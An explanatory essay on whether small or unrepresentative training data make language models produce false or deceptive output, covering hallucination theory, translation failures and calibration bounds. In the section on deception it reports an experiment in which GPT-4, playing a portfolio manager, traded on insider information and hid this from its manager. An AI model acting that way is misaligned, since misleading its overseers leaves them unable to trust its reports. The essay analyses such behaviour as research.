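# Do Small or Unrepresentative Training Datasets Make AI Systems More Likely to Produce False or Deceptive Output?

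## What the question asks, and how language models learn from data

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text and then produces new text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They answer questions, translate and write code, but some of what they produce is false. People often attribute this to the training data. They say that developers used too little text, or text that covers part of the world thoroughly and the rest hardly at all, and that the model makes up what is missing. Some people go further and call the output deceptive, or even fraudulent.

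The idea that small or unrepresentative training datasets make AI systems more likely to produce false or deceptive output has some merit, but it is too vague to test as stated. "Small" and "unrepresentative" can each refer to several properties of a dataset, which can vary independently. False output and deceptive output are also different faults with different causes.

### How a model learns from text

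Developers first collect text, much of it from the web, and clean it. They filter out harmful material, remove duplicates and try to improve the balance of topics and sources, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI capabilities and risks.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every word that might follow. The training program compares those probabilities with the word that actually follows and adjusts the model's parameters to make that word slightly more probable next time. Parameters (also called weights) are the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the model. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has about 600 billion of them. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months and uses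 billions or trillions of examples. The same parameters hold both the model's grammar and whatever it learns about the world, so it has no separate list of facts to consult.

Fine-tuning is later training of a pretrained model on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. The size that counts as "small" is much lower for fine-tuning than for pretraining. A thousand examples would be far too few for pretraining, but the same review mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000, which they had generated with stronger models. Developers usually add reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones.

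Nothing in pretraining marks a sentence as true or false. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, the model is given only examples of fluent language and has to approximate the distribution of such language. Mathematically, pretraining minimises the average of −log p(x), where x is a piece of text from the training data and p(x) is the probability the model gives it. The penalty is large when the model gives that text a low probability. The formula doesn't measure truth, but it indirectly favours true statements on many subjects because the true statement is also the most common one. For example, far more texts name Paris as the capital of France than name Lyon. Models also learn spelling and grammar well because they follow regular patterns.

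Birthdays follow no pattern. Suppose the training text has thousands of sentences in which a date follows "was born on", but none that gives the birthday of a certain village doctor. The model can learn that a date belongs there but not which one, so the formula favours spreading the probability over the whole calendar, about 1/365 for each day. A program that draws one of those dates will print a fluent, specific answer that is wrong 364 times out of 365. "I don't know" would be the better answer, but writers seldom put those words after "was born on".

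Real models behave this way. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A model can fail in this way and still be calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements are true. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Similarly, a model that gives each possible birthday a probability of 1/365 is calibrated. The problem arises when it has to name a date, because the reader sees the date but not the 1/365. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of this work published in *Nature*, proves that pretraining creates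 pressure towards falsehoods even when the training data contain no errors. It also links the rate of falsehoods about arbitrary facts to the share of those facts that appear only once in the data. The proof concerns models straight out of pretraining. Fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain, for example by saying "I don't know".

### What "small" and "unrepresentative" can mean

The simplest measure of a dataset is how many words it contains. Its coverage is how much of what users may ask about appears in it, and how often. A model trained only on a trillion words about cooking would learn almost nothing about contract law. A dataset is representative if its mix of subjects, languages and sources matches what people use the model for, so the same dataset can be representative for one use and badly skewed for another. An archive of English newspapers, for example, might suit a chatbot for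 British voters but not one for a clinic in Tehran.

Facts also differ in how often they appear in training data. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, while another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. Two datasets could mention the same people in the same number of words and still differ greatly in how often they repeat each fact. A developer who removes duplicate pages may reduce this repetition without narrowing the range of subjects.

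A dataset also has some share of errors, and a large dataset contains many. A dataset's provenance is where each piece of text came from, who or what wrote it, and how far it can be trusted. Provenance is easy to confuse with accuracy. An anonymous page may be entirely correct, but a developer who cannot tell who wrote it has few ways to judge whether it is correct without checking every claim.

Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers have used for training, shows that a dataset can be very large and still incomplete. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, puts its size at more than 9.5 petabytes, or 9.5 million gigabytes, collected since 2008. The archive's main crawl engineer, whom Baack quotes, denies that it contains the entire web and calls it "very, very small" compared with the number of web addresses that exist. Subjects documented only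 on pages outside the archive are missing from it, regardless of the archive's size.

The effect of adding data therefore depends on what is added. A million extra pages of machine-written text would increase the word count, but might add no new subject and could well increase the share of errors.

### Hallucination, learned falsehood and deception

A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated falsehood produced by a model (in translation, the word means output detached from the source text). Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, looking for the Production Guild of Great Britain. All three gave answers that fit the form of an acronym but were wrong. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek produced "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

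A learned falsehood is a false statement that a model repeats because its training data contained it. The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is an example. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two papers from the 1950s. When these were scanned, the software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Decades later the phrase appeared in Iranian papers, apparently through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. The researchers gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still reproduced the error. Developers such as OpenAI do not publish precise details of their training data, so the researchers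 compared what they knew of each model's sources and reasonably inferred that the phrase most likely entered through Common Crawl.

The chatbots failed on PGGB because they had not learned the right answer, whereas GPT-3 had learned its data rather well and failed on the microscopy phrase for that reason. More text of the same kind would not have helped GPT-3.

Output is deceptive if it misleads even though the model has the correct answer available, or if it serves to mislead the user. The best-known example is an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played the manager of a stock portfolio. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model received messages saying that the company needed better results, along with an insider tip from another employee. In some runs the model traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager,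 writing in its reasoning, "I can't admit to acting on insider information". A gap in the training data cannot explain why the model gave its manager a false account, because the true reason for the trade was already in the text the model was processing.

"Fraudulent" applies to this last kind of case, if it applies at all. Fraud is deceit for gain. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, starts from the traditional definition of deception, which requires that someone intentionally cause a belief that they know or believe to be false. The wrong answers about PGGB show no sign of this intent. Nothing suggests that the chatbots withheld the right answer, or that anything in them favoured misleading the reader. A swindler can use a model to write fraudulent letters, but Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive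 Mechanisms* that the deceptive objective is then the human's, unless the model itself selects misleading text for its effect.

Researchers disagree about whether words like "deceive" ever fit a model. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue for caution. They compare a model to an actor playing a gangster, whose convincing performance reveals little about the actor's own beliefs or behavior at home. In the trading experiment, the researchers supplied the role, the goal and the pressure. In other reports of deceptive models, the model may simply have made a factual error. Shkolnikov makes the same case for caution by imagining a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time the program trades and denies it, though nothing in it aims to mislead anybody. Some philosophers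 also reject the word "hallucination". Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that a program with no concern for truth neither lies nor hallucinates. They call what it does "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense.

Thormann sets out two arguments for the other side. The first is that people predict and explain a model's behaviour better when they describe it in terms of beliefs and goals than when they describe it as billions of multiplications, and some philosophers hold that this is all it takes to have beliefs and goals. The second draws on evidence from inside the models. Researchers feed a model true and false statements, record the internal activity each one produces, and train a simpler program to tell true from false using only that activity, which it can often do. If a model internally marks a statement as false and outputs it because it will mislead,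 refusing to call that deception seems like a quibble. Despite the coin flips, Shkolnikov also reports experiments on two families of models in which changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a deceptive answer.

The sceptics are right that a misleading output alone proves very little, but most of the question about training data can be answered without judging a machine's intentions. An experimenter can test whether a model has the correct answer available by asking the same question in a neutral setting. This test still distinguishes the trading report from the invented acronyms, though it is imperfect because a change of context easily changes what a model appears to believe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses this problem at length.

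### Two ways of counting wrong answers

Claims that one model "hallucinates more" than another often depend on whether the error rate is a share of all questions or only of the questions answered. For example, on a test of 100 factual questions that allows abstaining, a model that has learned little might abstain often, while one that has learned a lot might almost never abstain.

| | Model A | Model B |
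|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 30 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 15 |
| Abstentions | 50 | 5 |
| Accuracy (right answers out of 100) | 30% | 80% |
| Abstention rate (abstentions out of 100) | 50% | 5% |
| Error rate (wrong answers out of 100) | 20% | 15% |
| Guessing rate (wrong answers out of all questions not answered correctly) | 20 of 70, or 29% | 15 of 20, or 75% |

Model B has the lower error rate but a much higher guessing rate. Both measures are called hallucination rates. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for the error rate, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses "hallucination rate" for the guessing rate and counts partly correct answers among those not answered correctly. A user who wants to know how often a model will give a false answer needs the error rate. The guessing rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

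A little arithmetic connects the two:

error rate = (1 − accuracy) × guessing rate

For model A, the error rate is 0.70 × 0.29, or about 0.20. Limited training data most directly affects the first factor, since a model trained on fewer facts will answer fewer questions correctly. The second factor determines how many of the remaining questions get false answers, and developers can influence it separately. A model that abstained on everything it had not learned would have an error rate of zero, however little text it was trained on. Tests that score only accuracy discourage abstaining because, as OpenAI points out, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none.

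The nine cases examine different aspects of training data. Google Translate's prophecies show how the amount of text in a language matters, and the case of one-off facts shows the effect of repetition. The cases on obscure subjects and small models show the limits of coverage, while the one on deliberately corrupted text is about the share of errors. Machine-translated encyclopaedias and planted documents concern where the text comes from. The two fine-tuning cases vary what a small set of examples contains.

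## Translation with little text: Google Translate's religious prophecies of 2018

In July 2018, Reddit users shared strange output from Google Translate. In the best-known example, someone typed "dog" 19 times, marked the text as Maori and asked for English. Motherboard reported that the translation put the Doomsday Clock at "three minutes at twelve" and included the words "we are increasingly approaching the end times and Jesus' return". Strings of "ag" produced sentences about the sons of Gershon and the name of the LORD. Motherboard gives the input language for these strings as Somali, while Kelleher (2018), in *Google Translate’s AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies*, gives it as Irish. Some people on Twitter blamed ghosts or demons, and some Reddit users suspected that Google had trained the system on private messages.

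Translation is a good first case for studying small datasets because the data are easy to count. A translation system learns mainly from sentences paired with their translations, called parallel text. English and French have more than 100 million such pairs, while a low-resource language, one with little digital text, may have fewer than 100,000.

### What Google confirmed and what others inferred

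In Google's first reply, spokesman Justin Burr told Motherboard that the service learns from translations on the web and has no access to private messages. He attributed the prophecies to "inputting nonsense into the system" and declined to say whether the training data included religious texts. After Motherboard sent Google one of the messages, that translation disappeared from the service.

The idea that religious training text caused the prophecies was a reasonable inference by people outside Google. Sean Colbath, who worked on machine translation at BBN Technologies, pointed out that the languages with the strangest results (Somali, Hawaiian and Maori) had less translated text than English or Chinese. The Bible exists in many languages, so Google might have trained on it because little else was available. Alexander Rush, then at Harvard, agreed that this could explain some of the output,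 and Motherboard noticed that several Somali results resembled verses in Exodus and Numbers.

Half a year later Google more or less confirmed this. In The Verge's *Google's head of translation on fighting bias in language* (January 2019), Macduff Hughes said that such output usually appears because the training data for the language contain a lot of religious text. Google trains each language pair on whatever it can find on the web, and for some languages the first translated material it found was the Bible. When the input is gibberish, the model outputs something common on the target side of that data. Hughes said that training on legal documents would have produced legalese instead. For Maori to English, the target side is the English half of the Maori pairs, which explains why the prophecies came out in English.

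Hughes was describing what usually happens and did not trace the "dog" message to any document. The message mentions the Doomsday Clock, which dates from 1947, so the Bible cannot be its only source. A modern religious tract or website seems more likely. Hutchinson (2024) notes in *Modeling the Sacred* that language researchers do frequently use translations of religious texts when other data are scarce.

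### How a translator loses touch with its source

Google had switched to neural machine translation in 2016. A typical system of this kind has two parts. The encoder turns the source sentence into numbers, and the decoder uses them to write the translation one word at a time. At each position the decoder computes

p(next word | source sentence, words written so far)

and picks a likely word. After "the name of the", a decoder trained on a lot of scripture can predict "LORD" without any help from the source. Normally the source sentence rules out most continuations. Nineteen repetitions of an English word marked as Maori rule out almost nothing, so the probabilities drift towards

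p(next word | words written so far),

which reflects only what was common in the English half of the Maori training text. Each religious word then makes another religious word more probable. The training also gives the decoder no good way to stop. Rush described such models as trained to produce something that looks like human language "at all costs".

A shortage of parallel text makes this worse because the model has few examples to teach it which source words should control which output words. The shortage also tends to narrow the range of text that the decoder falls back on. But it does not determine the subject of the output, since an equally small Maori collection of recipes would presumably have produced recipes.

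The prophecies were hallucinations in the sense used in machine translation, meaning output unrelated to the source text. They were not deceptive, because the system had no correct translation to withhold. The best response would have been to return the words unchanged. Hughes said Google was working on the problem of nonsense input producing sensible-looking output.

### Too few sentences, or wrong ones?

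Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, tested what kind of training data makes a translation model hallucinate, or produce output unrelated to the source. They began with 160,000 German-English sentence pairs, few enough to count as low-resource by a common threshold. They trained one model on these pairs alone and four others on the same pairs plus about 21,000 mismatched ones, in which the "translation" had nothing to do with the source. The mismatched pairs made up about 12% of the combined data, and the four models differed only in how the mismatched sentences repeated. Each model translated 21 test sentences, and the researchers identified the hallucinations by hand.

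| Mismatched pairs added | Result on 21 sentences, German to English |
|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations |
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different wrong translation | 7 hallucinations, none of them repetitive |
| 21,000 different sources sharing 21 wrong translations | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact copies of a training sentence |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different wrong translations | 16 repetitive hallucinations |
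| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | The model reproduced the wrong translations exactly |

The wrong pairs produced hallucinations, while the clean model hallucinated on none of the 21 sentences. That is a small sample, and German and English are closely related, but evidently a dataset of this size does not have to produce hallucinations.

The case with 21 shared translations comes closest to the prophecies. The model learned from its training data that many unrelated source sentences can have the same English translation, and it sometimes reproduced one of those translations whole when given a sentence it had never seen. It translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation to avoid in future as a football player's remark that "he had never experienced a victory like this". When the same source had a thousand different translations, the output tended to repeat phrases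 such as "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades". The effects were weaker from English to German, with 3, 2 and 10 hallucinations compared with 7, 9 and 16 from German to English.

A developer who looked only at ordinary quality scores would have missed this problem. On a standard test, the clean German-to-English model scored 33.65 BLEU, a measure of how much the wording overlaps with a human translation. The four spoiled models scored between 33.26 and 34.03.

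Unusual sentences in the training data can lead to hallucinations even when their translations are correct. In a separate experiment, Raunak and colleagues trained ten models on different random subsets of the data to find memorised pairs, which a model translates well only if it has trained on that very pair. They then placed each of 30 common words in front of the source sentence. At least one of these words caused a hallucination in 51 of the 100 most strongly memorised sentences, but in only 1 of 100 others. With a cruder measure of memorisation, the counts were 8 and 4. A model that has memorised an unusual sentence whole, without learning how to translate its parts, may have little basis for translating it once it changes slightly.

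### Hallucination rates by amount of data

These were small models, and the 2018 prophecies came from gibberish input. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) measured how often large systems hallucinate on ordinary sentences. The researchers studied M2M-100, a family of three Meta translation models that cover 100 languages. All three were trained on the same 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web. For each of 32 languages, the researchers had every model translate about 2,000 Wikipedia sentences into English and about 2,000 from English. A language counts as low-resource here if it has at most a million sentence pairs with English, and as high-resource if it has more than 100 million.

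The researchers looked for detached translations by estimating how much each output depended on the source text and how much on the words already written. They looked for repetitive translations by counting recurring four-word phrases. The table gives average rates and includes SMaLL100, a smaller model related to M2M-100 and trained on a more balanced dataset.

| Model | Parameters | Low-resource | Medium-resource | High-resource |
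|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, small | 418 million | 15.2% | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M-100, medium | 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| M2M-100, large | 12 billion | 11.2% | 0.034% | 0.000% |
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.4% | 0.055% | 0.005% |

The large model hallucinated about 330 times as often in low-resource languages as in medium-resource ones. This is strong evidence that a shortage of text in a language leads to false output in that language. But a few very bad translation directions raise the low-resource average, and the large model's median rate across these directions was only 2.2%. The medium-sized model hallucinated on nearly half the sentences in directions with little or no parallel text, such as Romanian to Armenian and Afrikaans to Zulu.

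The large model has 29 times as many parameters as the small one, but its hallucination rate in low-resource languages was only about a quarter lower. Translation direction mattered more than size, with the small model hallucinating on 6.2% of sentences when translating out of English and 1.8% when translating into it. The models also relied less on the source in low-resource languages and when translating out of English, which fits the mechanism described above.

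Subject matter made less difference than language. In low-resource translation directions, the large model's hallucination rate was 0.6% on medical sentences, compared with 1.0% on Wikipedia sentences in the same directions. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that medicine was not really new to the models because their training data, 7 billion sentence pairs from the web, covered so many subjects.

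The researchers could also examine training data, which outsiders could not do with Google Translate. More than one in eight of the hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language. The same phrases appeared for unrelated source sentences and in different models, and the researchers found exact matches among the translations in the Common Crawl text behind the training set. Colbath and Rush could only suggest such a link to training data for the prophecies. The matches also show that a hallucination can consist of words copied from the training data and attached to the wrong source sentence.

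### SMaLL100: less data, better balanced

The smallest languages in M2M-100's training data have few sentences, and those sentences are a tiny fraction of a dataset full of English, French and Spanish. In *SMaLL-100*, Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues (2022) increased that fraction by drawing 100,000 sentence pairs for every pair of languages, repeating data where fewer existed. This came to 456 million sentence pairs, about 6% of what M2M-100 used.

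Suppose two languages have 50,000 sentence pairs between them, or about 0.0007% of 7.5 billion pairs. Repeating each pair once brings the total to 100,000, which is about 0.022% of the balanced set, a share 33 times as large. The model gets no new sentences in either language, but it has much less text in other languages to learn alongside them.

SMaLL100 hallucinated on 2.4% of low-resource translations, compared with 11.2% for its 12-billion-parameter teacher model. In medium-resource languages, which model hallucinated less depended on the test. SMaLL100 hallucinated less often when the source contained small typing errors (0.009% against 0.017%) and when neither language was English (0.054% against 0.077%), but slightly more often on clean sentences translated to and from English (0.055% against 0.034%).

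So a developer can cut the total data by 94% and get fewer hallucinations where they are most common. This refutes the claim that a smaller dataset always means more false output. But Mohammadshahi and colleagues also changed several other things, so the result doesn't show that balance alone reduced the hallucinations.

Most importantly, SMaLL100 began with weights from the small M2M-100 model, which had already learned from the full 7.5 billion pairs. It then learned partly by distillation, in which a student model imitates the probabilities that a larger teacher gives to each possible word. Its decoder also has only 3 layers, while M2M-100's has 12. Guerreiro and colleagues suspect that a weaker decoder has to rely more on the encoder, and therefore on the source text. Their measurements support this, since SMaLL100 relied on the source more than the M2M-100 models did, and to about the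 same degree at every resource level.

Distillation is not an obvious explanation by itself, since it can also spread hallucinations. SMaLL100 copied some of its teacher's toxic output word for word. Developers train students on translations produced by a model. When Raunak and colleagues ran an automatic detector on a set of human translations and a model's translations of the same sentences, it flagged 41 of the human translations as suspect and 120 of the model's. The distillation method also matters. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that students trained on several alternative translations of each sentence mostly hallucinated less than students trained on one. English to Bambara was an exception, because the teacher was particularly poor at that language pair.

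Mohammadshahi and colleagues also trained a model with the same balanced data and short decoder but without distillation. It averaged 8.4 on a BLEU-type scale, against 7.3 for the small M2M-100 model and 10.7 for SMaLL100. Balance and the new design therefore seem to improve translations even without distillation, but Guerreiro and colleagues did not measure how often this model hallucinates. The score is not a reliable guide to that, because a translation can stay closer to its source and still be bad. From English into Welsh, SMaLL100 scored 9.4 and the 12-billion-parameter model 26.5.

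### Chatbots across languages

Chatbots learn to translate largely from ordinary text in each language, without needing sentence pairs, and they fail differently from systems trained on such pairs. When Guerreiro and colleagues tested ChatGPT in March 2023, its hallucinations were often in the wrong language or failed attempts to translate. Once it replied, in Vietnamese, that it couldn't translate the sentence into Vietnamese because the sentence was in English.

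The problem persists in languages with very little text. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude on pandemic-related sentences in 36 languages. All of them handled languages such as French and Indonesian well, but some scored below 5 BLEU when translating from English into Dinka, a language of South Sudan. The researchers treat scores that low as a sign of hallucination in the chatbots. The Gemini and Claude versions were small, cheap models, so stronger ones may do better.

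But a shortage of text does not explain every failure in these languages. On a 100-point quality scale, Google's translations from Somali into English fell from 57.5 in 2023 to 37.1 in 2025, then rose to 59.4 in 2026. The supply of Somali text can hardly have shrunk and recovered in three years, so Google must have changed something else.

The evidence on question answering conflicts. In *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) had models write biographies in 19 languages and checked them against Wikipedia. They found that hallucination rates differed, especially between high- and low-resource languages. *CCL-XCoT* (2025) reports a much wider gap, with a hallucination-free rate of 85% in English and 24% in low-resource languages.

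Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, looked for a link with the amount of text and found none. They put 51,133 questions in 30 languages to 11 open models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. The questions came from GPT-4, which wrote them from Wikipedia articles in each language. A detector then marked words in the answers that the article did not support, and the researchers corrected for the detector's own mistakes:

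hallucination rate = (precision × words flagged) / (recall × all words)

Precision is the share of flagged words that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated words that the detector flags. Suppose the detector flags 100 words out of 1,000, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75. Then 60 of the flagged words are hallucinated. Those 60 are three quarters of all the hallucinated words, so there are 80 in total, a rate of 8%.

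Sindhi had the lowest hallucination rate, at 5.8%, despite having only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, and Hebrew had the highest, at 16.8%. Across the 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia. Models gave longer answers in languages with more text, and those answers contained more hallucinated words in total but not a larger proportion.

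Smaller models and models that officially support more languages hallucinated more overall. The correlation with the number of languages is strong (r = 0.88), but it comes from only a few model families and is barely statistically significant. The correlation would fit the idea that supporting more languages leaves a small model less capacity for each one, since the gap in hallucination rates between small and large models widened as the number of languages grew.

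The lack of a link with digital presence should be treated with some caution. Islam and colleagues had human labels for only five languages, all high-resource, and for the rest they relied on errors that GPT-4 had inserted on purpose. The two methods gave similar estimates in the five languages (r = 0.83), but that is little evidence that they would agree in Sindhi. The questions also differed between languages because they came from different Wikipedias, so the Sindhi questions may have been easier.

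In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) found the opposite pattern on a different task. They gave five models a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appeared word for word in the passage, so the models did not need to remember any facts. The table shows the share of answers in which their detector found at least one hallucination.

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
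|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters) | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Largest (Cogito, 70 billion parameters) | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The detector may raise more false alarms in languages with less text. Models also split Icelandic words into more pieces, which gives the detector more chances to flag an error. These problems could inflate the Icelandic figures, though only a very poor detector would explain the whole gap between 3% and 19%.

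The two results are compatible if scarce text harms a model's command of a language more reliably than it harms the factual accuracy of its answers. Thoresen and Smart's test depends almost entirely on reading and writing the language. Islam and colleagues' questions also depend on facts, which a model may have learned from text in another language. But four languages are too few to settle the matter, and a fair comparison would put the same questions to the same models in all 30.

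## Facts that appear once in the training data

Even in English, which has far more text than Maori or Dinka, most people's birthdays appear rarely or never. According to a mathematical theory, a pretrained model's hallucination rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, is at least roughly the singleton rate, which is the share of fact mentions in the training data that concern a fact mentioned exactly once. The theory assumes that the training data contains no errors, so it shows the effect of repetition alone.

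### Estimating what a sample has missed

Alan Turing devised the statistical method behind the theory, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a developer has collected ten mentions of birthdays. Five concern Einstein, two concern Marie Curie, and three other people have one mention each. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next mention will concern somebody new as the singleton rate, which is the share of mentions that concern a person mentioned only once. Here that is 3 out of 10, or 30%.

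We can see why this works by removing each mention in turn and checking whether the same person appears in the other nine. Einstein and Curie always do, but the three people mentioned only once do not, so in 3 cases out of 10 the removed mention is of someone who isn't in the other nine. The next mention comes from the same source as these ten, so it should name a new person about as often.

The algebra is short. If each mention has probability p of concerning a certain person, that person is absent from n independent mentions with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the next mention concerns somebody absent from the sample is the missing mass, and on average it equals

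Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ,

where the sum runs over all people. The average singleton rate is Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, the same formula with one mention fewer. In a large sample the difference is negligible.

The missing mass is a share of mentions rather than of people, so a dataset may leave out nine tenths of the world's population and still have a small missing mass if nearly everything people write is about the other tenth.

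Under a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use in their *Nature* paper, the estimate has a 99% probability of being within 19 percentage points of the true missing mass for 1,000 mentions, and within 0.6 points for a million. The guarantee requires mentions to be independent, but in real text they cluster. An article that names somebody once often names them again a few lines later. *Forking* (2026) tested a Good-Turing estimate on about 50 million tokens (words and pieces of words) of natural text, and a second sample contained more new continuations than the estimate predicted. If facts cluster in the same way, the singleton rate understates what a dataset has missed.

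### From missing facts to false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) links facts missing from the training data to false statements by the model. Suppose the missing mass for birthdays is 20%. A calibrated model puts about 20% of its probability on birthday statements that were not in its training data, because that is how often such statements appear in real text. The model has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and only one of 365 possible dates is correct for each person, so almost all of the 20% goes to false statements.

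A model could avoid making up birthdays by repeating only those in its training data. But it would no longer be calibrated, because it would give those birthdays 100% of the probability when they make up only 80% of real mentions.

In its simplest form, the Kalai-Vempala bound holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

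Here n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration is the share of the model's probability that one would have to move to make the model calibrated. To measure it, one groups all statements to which the model gives the same probability and compares that probability with the group's average frequency in real text. The term 7/√n allows for bad luck in sampling and is 22 percentage points for 1,000 documents and 0.7 for a million.

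One of the bound's assumptions is that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing in the training data helps to work out the missing ones. Kalai and Vempala express this by treating every unseen statement as equally likely to be true. Birthdays come close to meeting this condition, but arithmetic does not, because a model that has learned the rules can work out that 17 is less than 252,395 without having read it. A looser version of the bound lets some unseen statements be more likely than others, but it requires a larger correction.

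The training documents must also be free of errors, contain at most one fact each, and be independent draws from a world that does not change. The model must write without a question from a user. Most of these simplifications make the model's task easier than in practice, so real hallucination rates could well be higher. Kalai and Vempala admit that some might make it harder. For example, a model might hallucinate less if it learned from documents with several related facts.

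Finally, the 2024 bound is informative only when false statements vastly outnumber true ones. The paper's example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. There are so many possible combinations of person, food, place and day that the ratio of true to false statements hardly matters. For birthdays the ratio is 1 to 364, and the bound subtracts 300 times that, or 82 percentage points, from the singleton rate. At this level of certainty, the bound therefore guarantees almost nothing about birthdays. The reasoning behind it still applies, and the later *Nature* paper fixed this problem.

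Kalai and Vempala also showed that their lower bound on the hallucination rate can't be raised much in general. They describe a simple program that memorises its training facts and mixes them with random unseen statements in the right proportion. The program is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate.

### Are real models calibrated?

The bound is informative only if miscalibration is small. Kalai and Vempala's version of miscalibration is hard to measure in a real model, because that would require the probability of every possible statement. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a related kind of calibration in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They asked models the same question many times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of the most common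 answer as the model's confidence. A model that is calibrated in this sense is right on about 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The researchers attribute this to pretraining, which seldom leaves easy improvements to a model's predictions unmade. If a model were 70% confident on questions that it got right only 60% of the time, for example, lowering its confidence would improve its predictions.

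Calibration broke down in models that had gone through reinforcement learning to follow instructions, and when models reasoned step by step before answering. Most people use models of this kind. The bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, so the minimum hallucination rate it guarantees for these models may be very low. Miscalibration can be useful, as when a model abstains whenever it is unsure, but a model that has become overconfident may hallucinate more than before. Kalai and Vempala say that, despite their paper's title, their result does not make hallucination inevitable, and that later training can reduce it while making the model less calibrated.

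### Why generating is harder than judging

In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues prove a more general theorem. It covers errors of every kind, from misspellings to false birthdays, by comparing the task of writing valid statements with the task of recognising them.

Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as they occur in real text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. One looks up the probability that it gives to each item and marks the item valid if the probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

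error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements. The term δ is a mild measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

For one person whose birthday is not in the training data, there are 364 wrong dates and one correct date, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold, and so marks them all invalid. It is wrong only about the correct date, but that date makes up half of the test, so its error rate in judging is 50%. No date's probability is above the threshold, so δ is zero and the floor is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate in generating dates is 364 out of 365, also 99.7%.

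The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. When the judge accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability above 1/E, while the statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's generation error rate as to its judging error rate. For true statements that the judge rejects, the proof uses calibration, which requires the model to produce low-probability statements about as often as they appear in real text. The valid ones have a total probability of at most V/E, because each has a probability of at most 1/E, so the rest of the low-probability output must be errors.

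The theorem also explains why models write so grammatically. Because grammar and spelling follow rules, a model can learn to tell "Greetings" from "Greatings". Its error rate in judging whether text is correct is then close to zero, and the theorem sets no minimum for its error rate in generating text. Capital cities follow no rule, but nearly all of them appear many times in the training data, so the model can memorise them.

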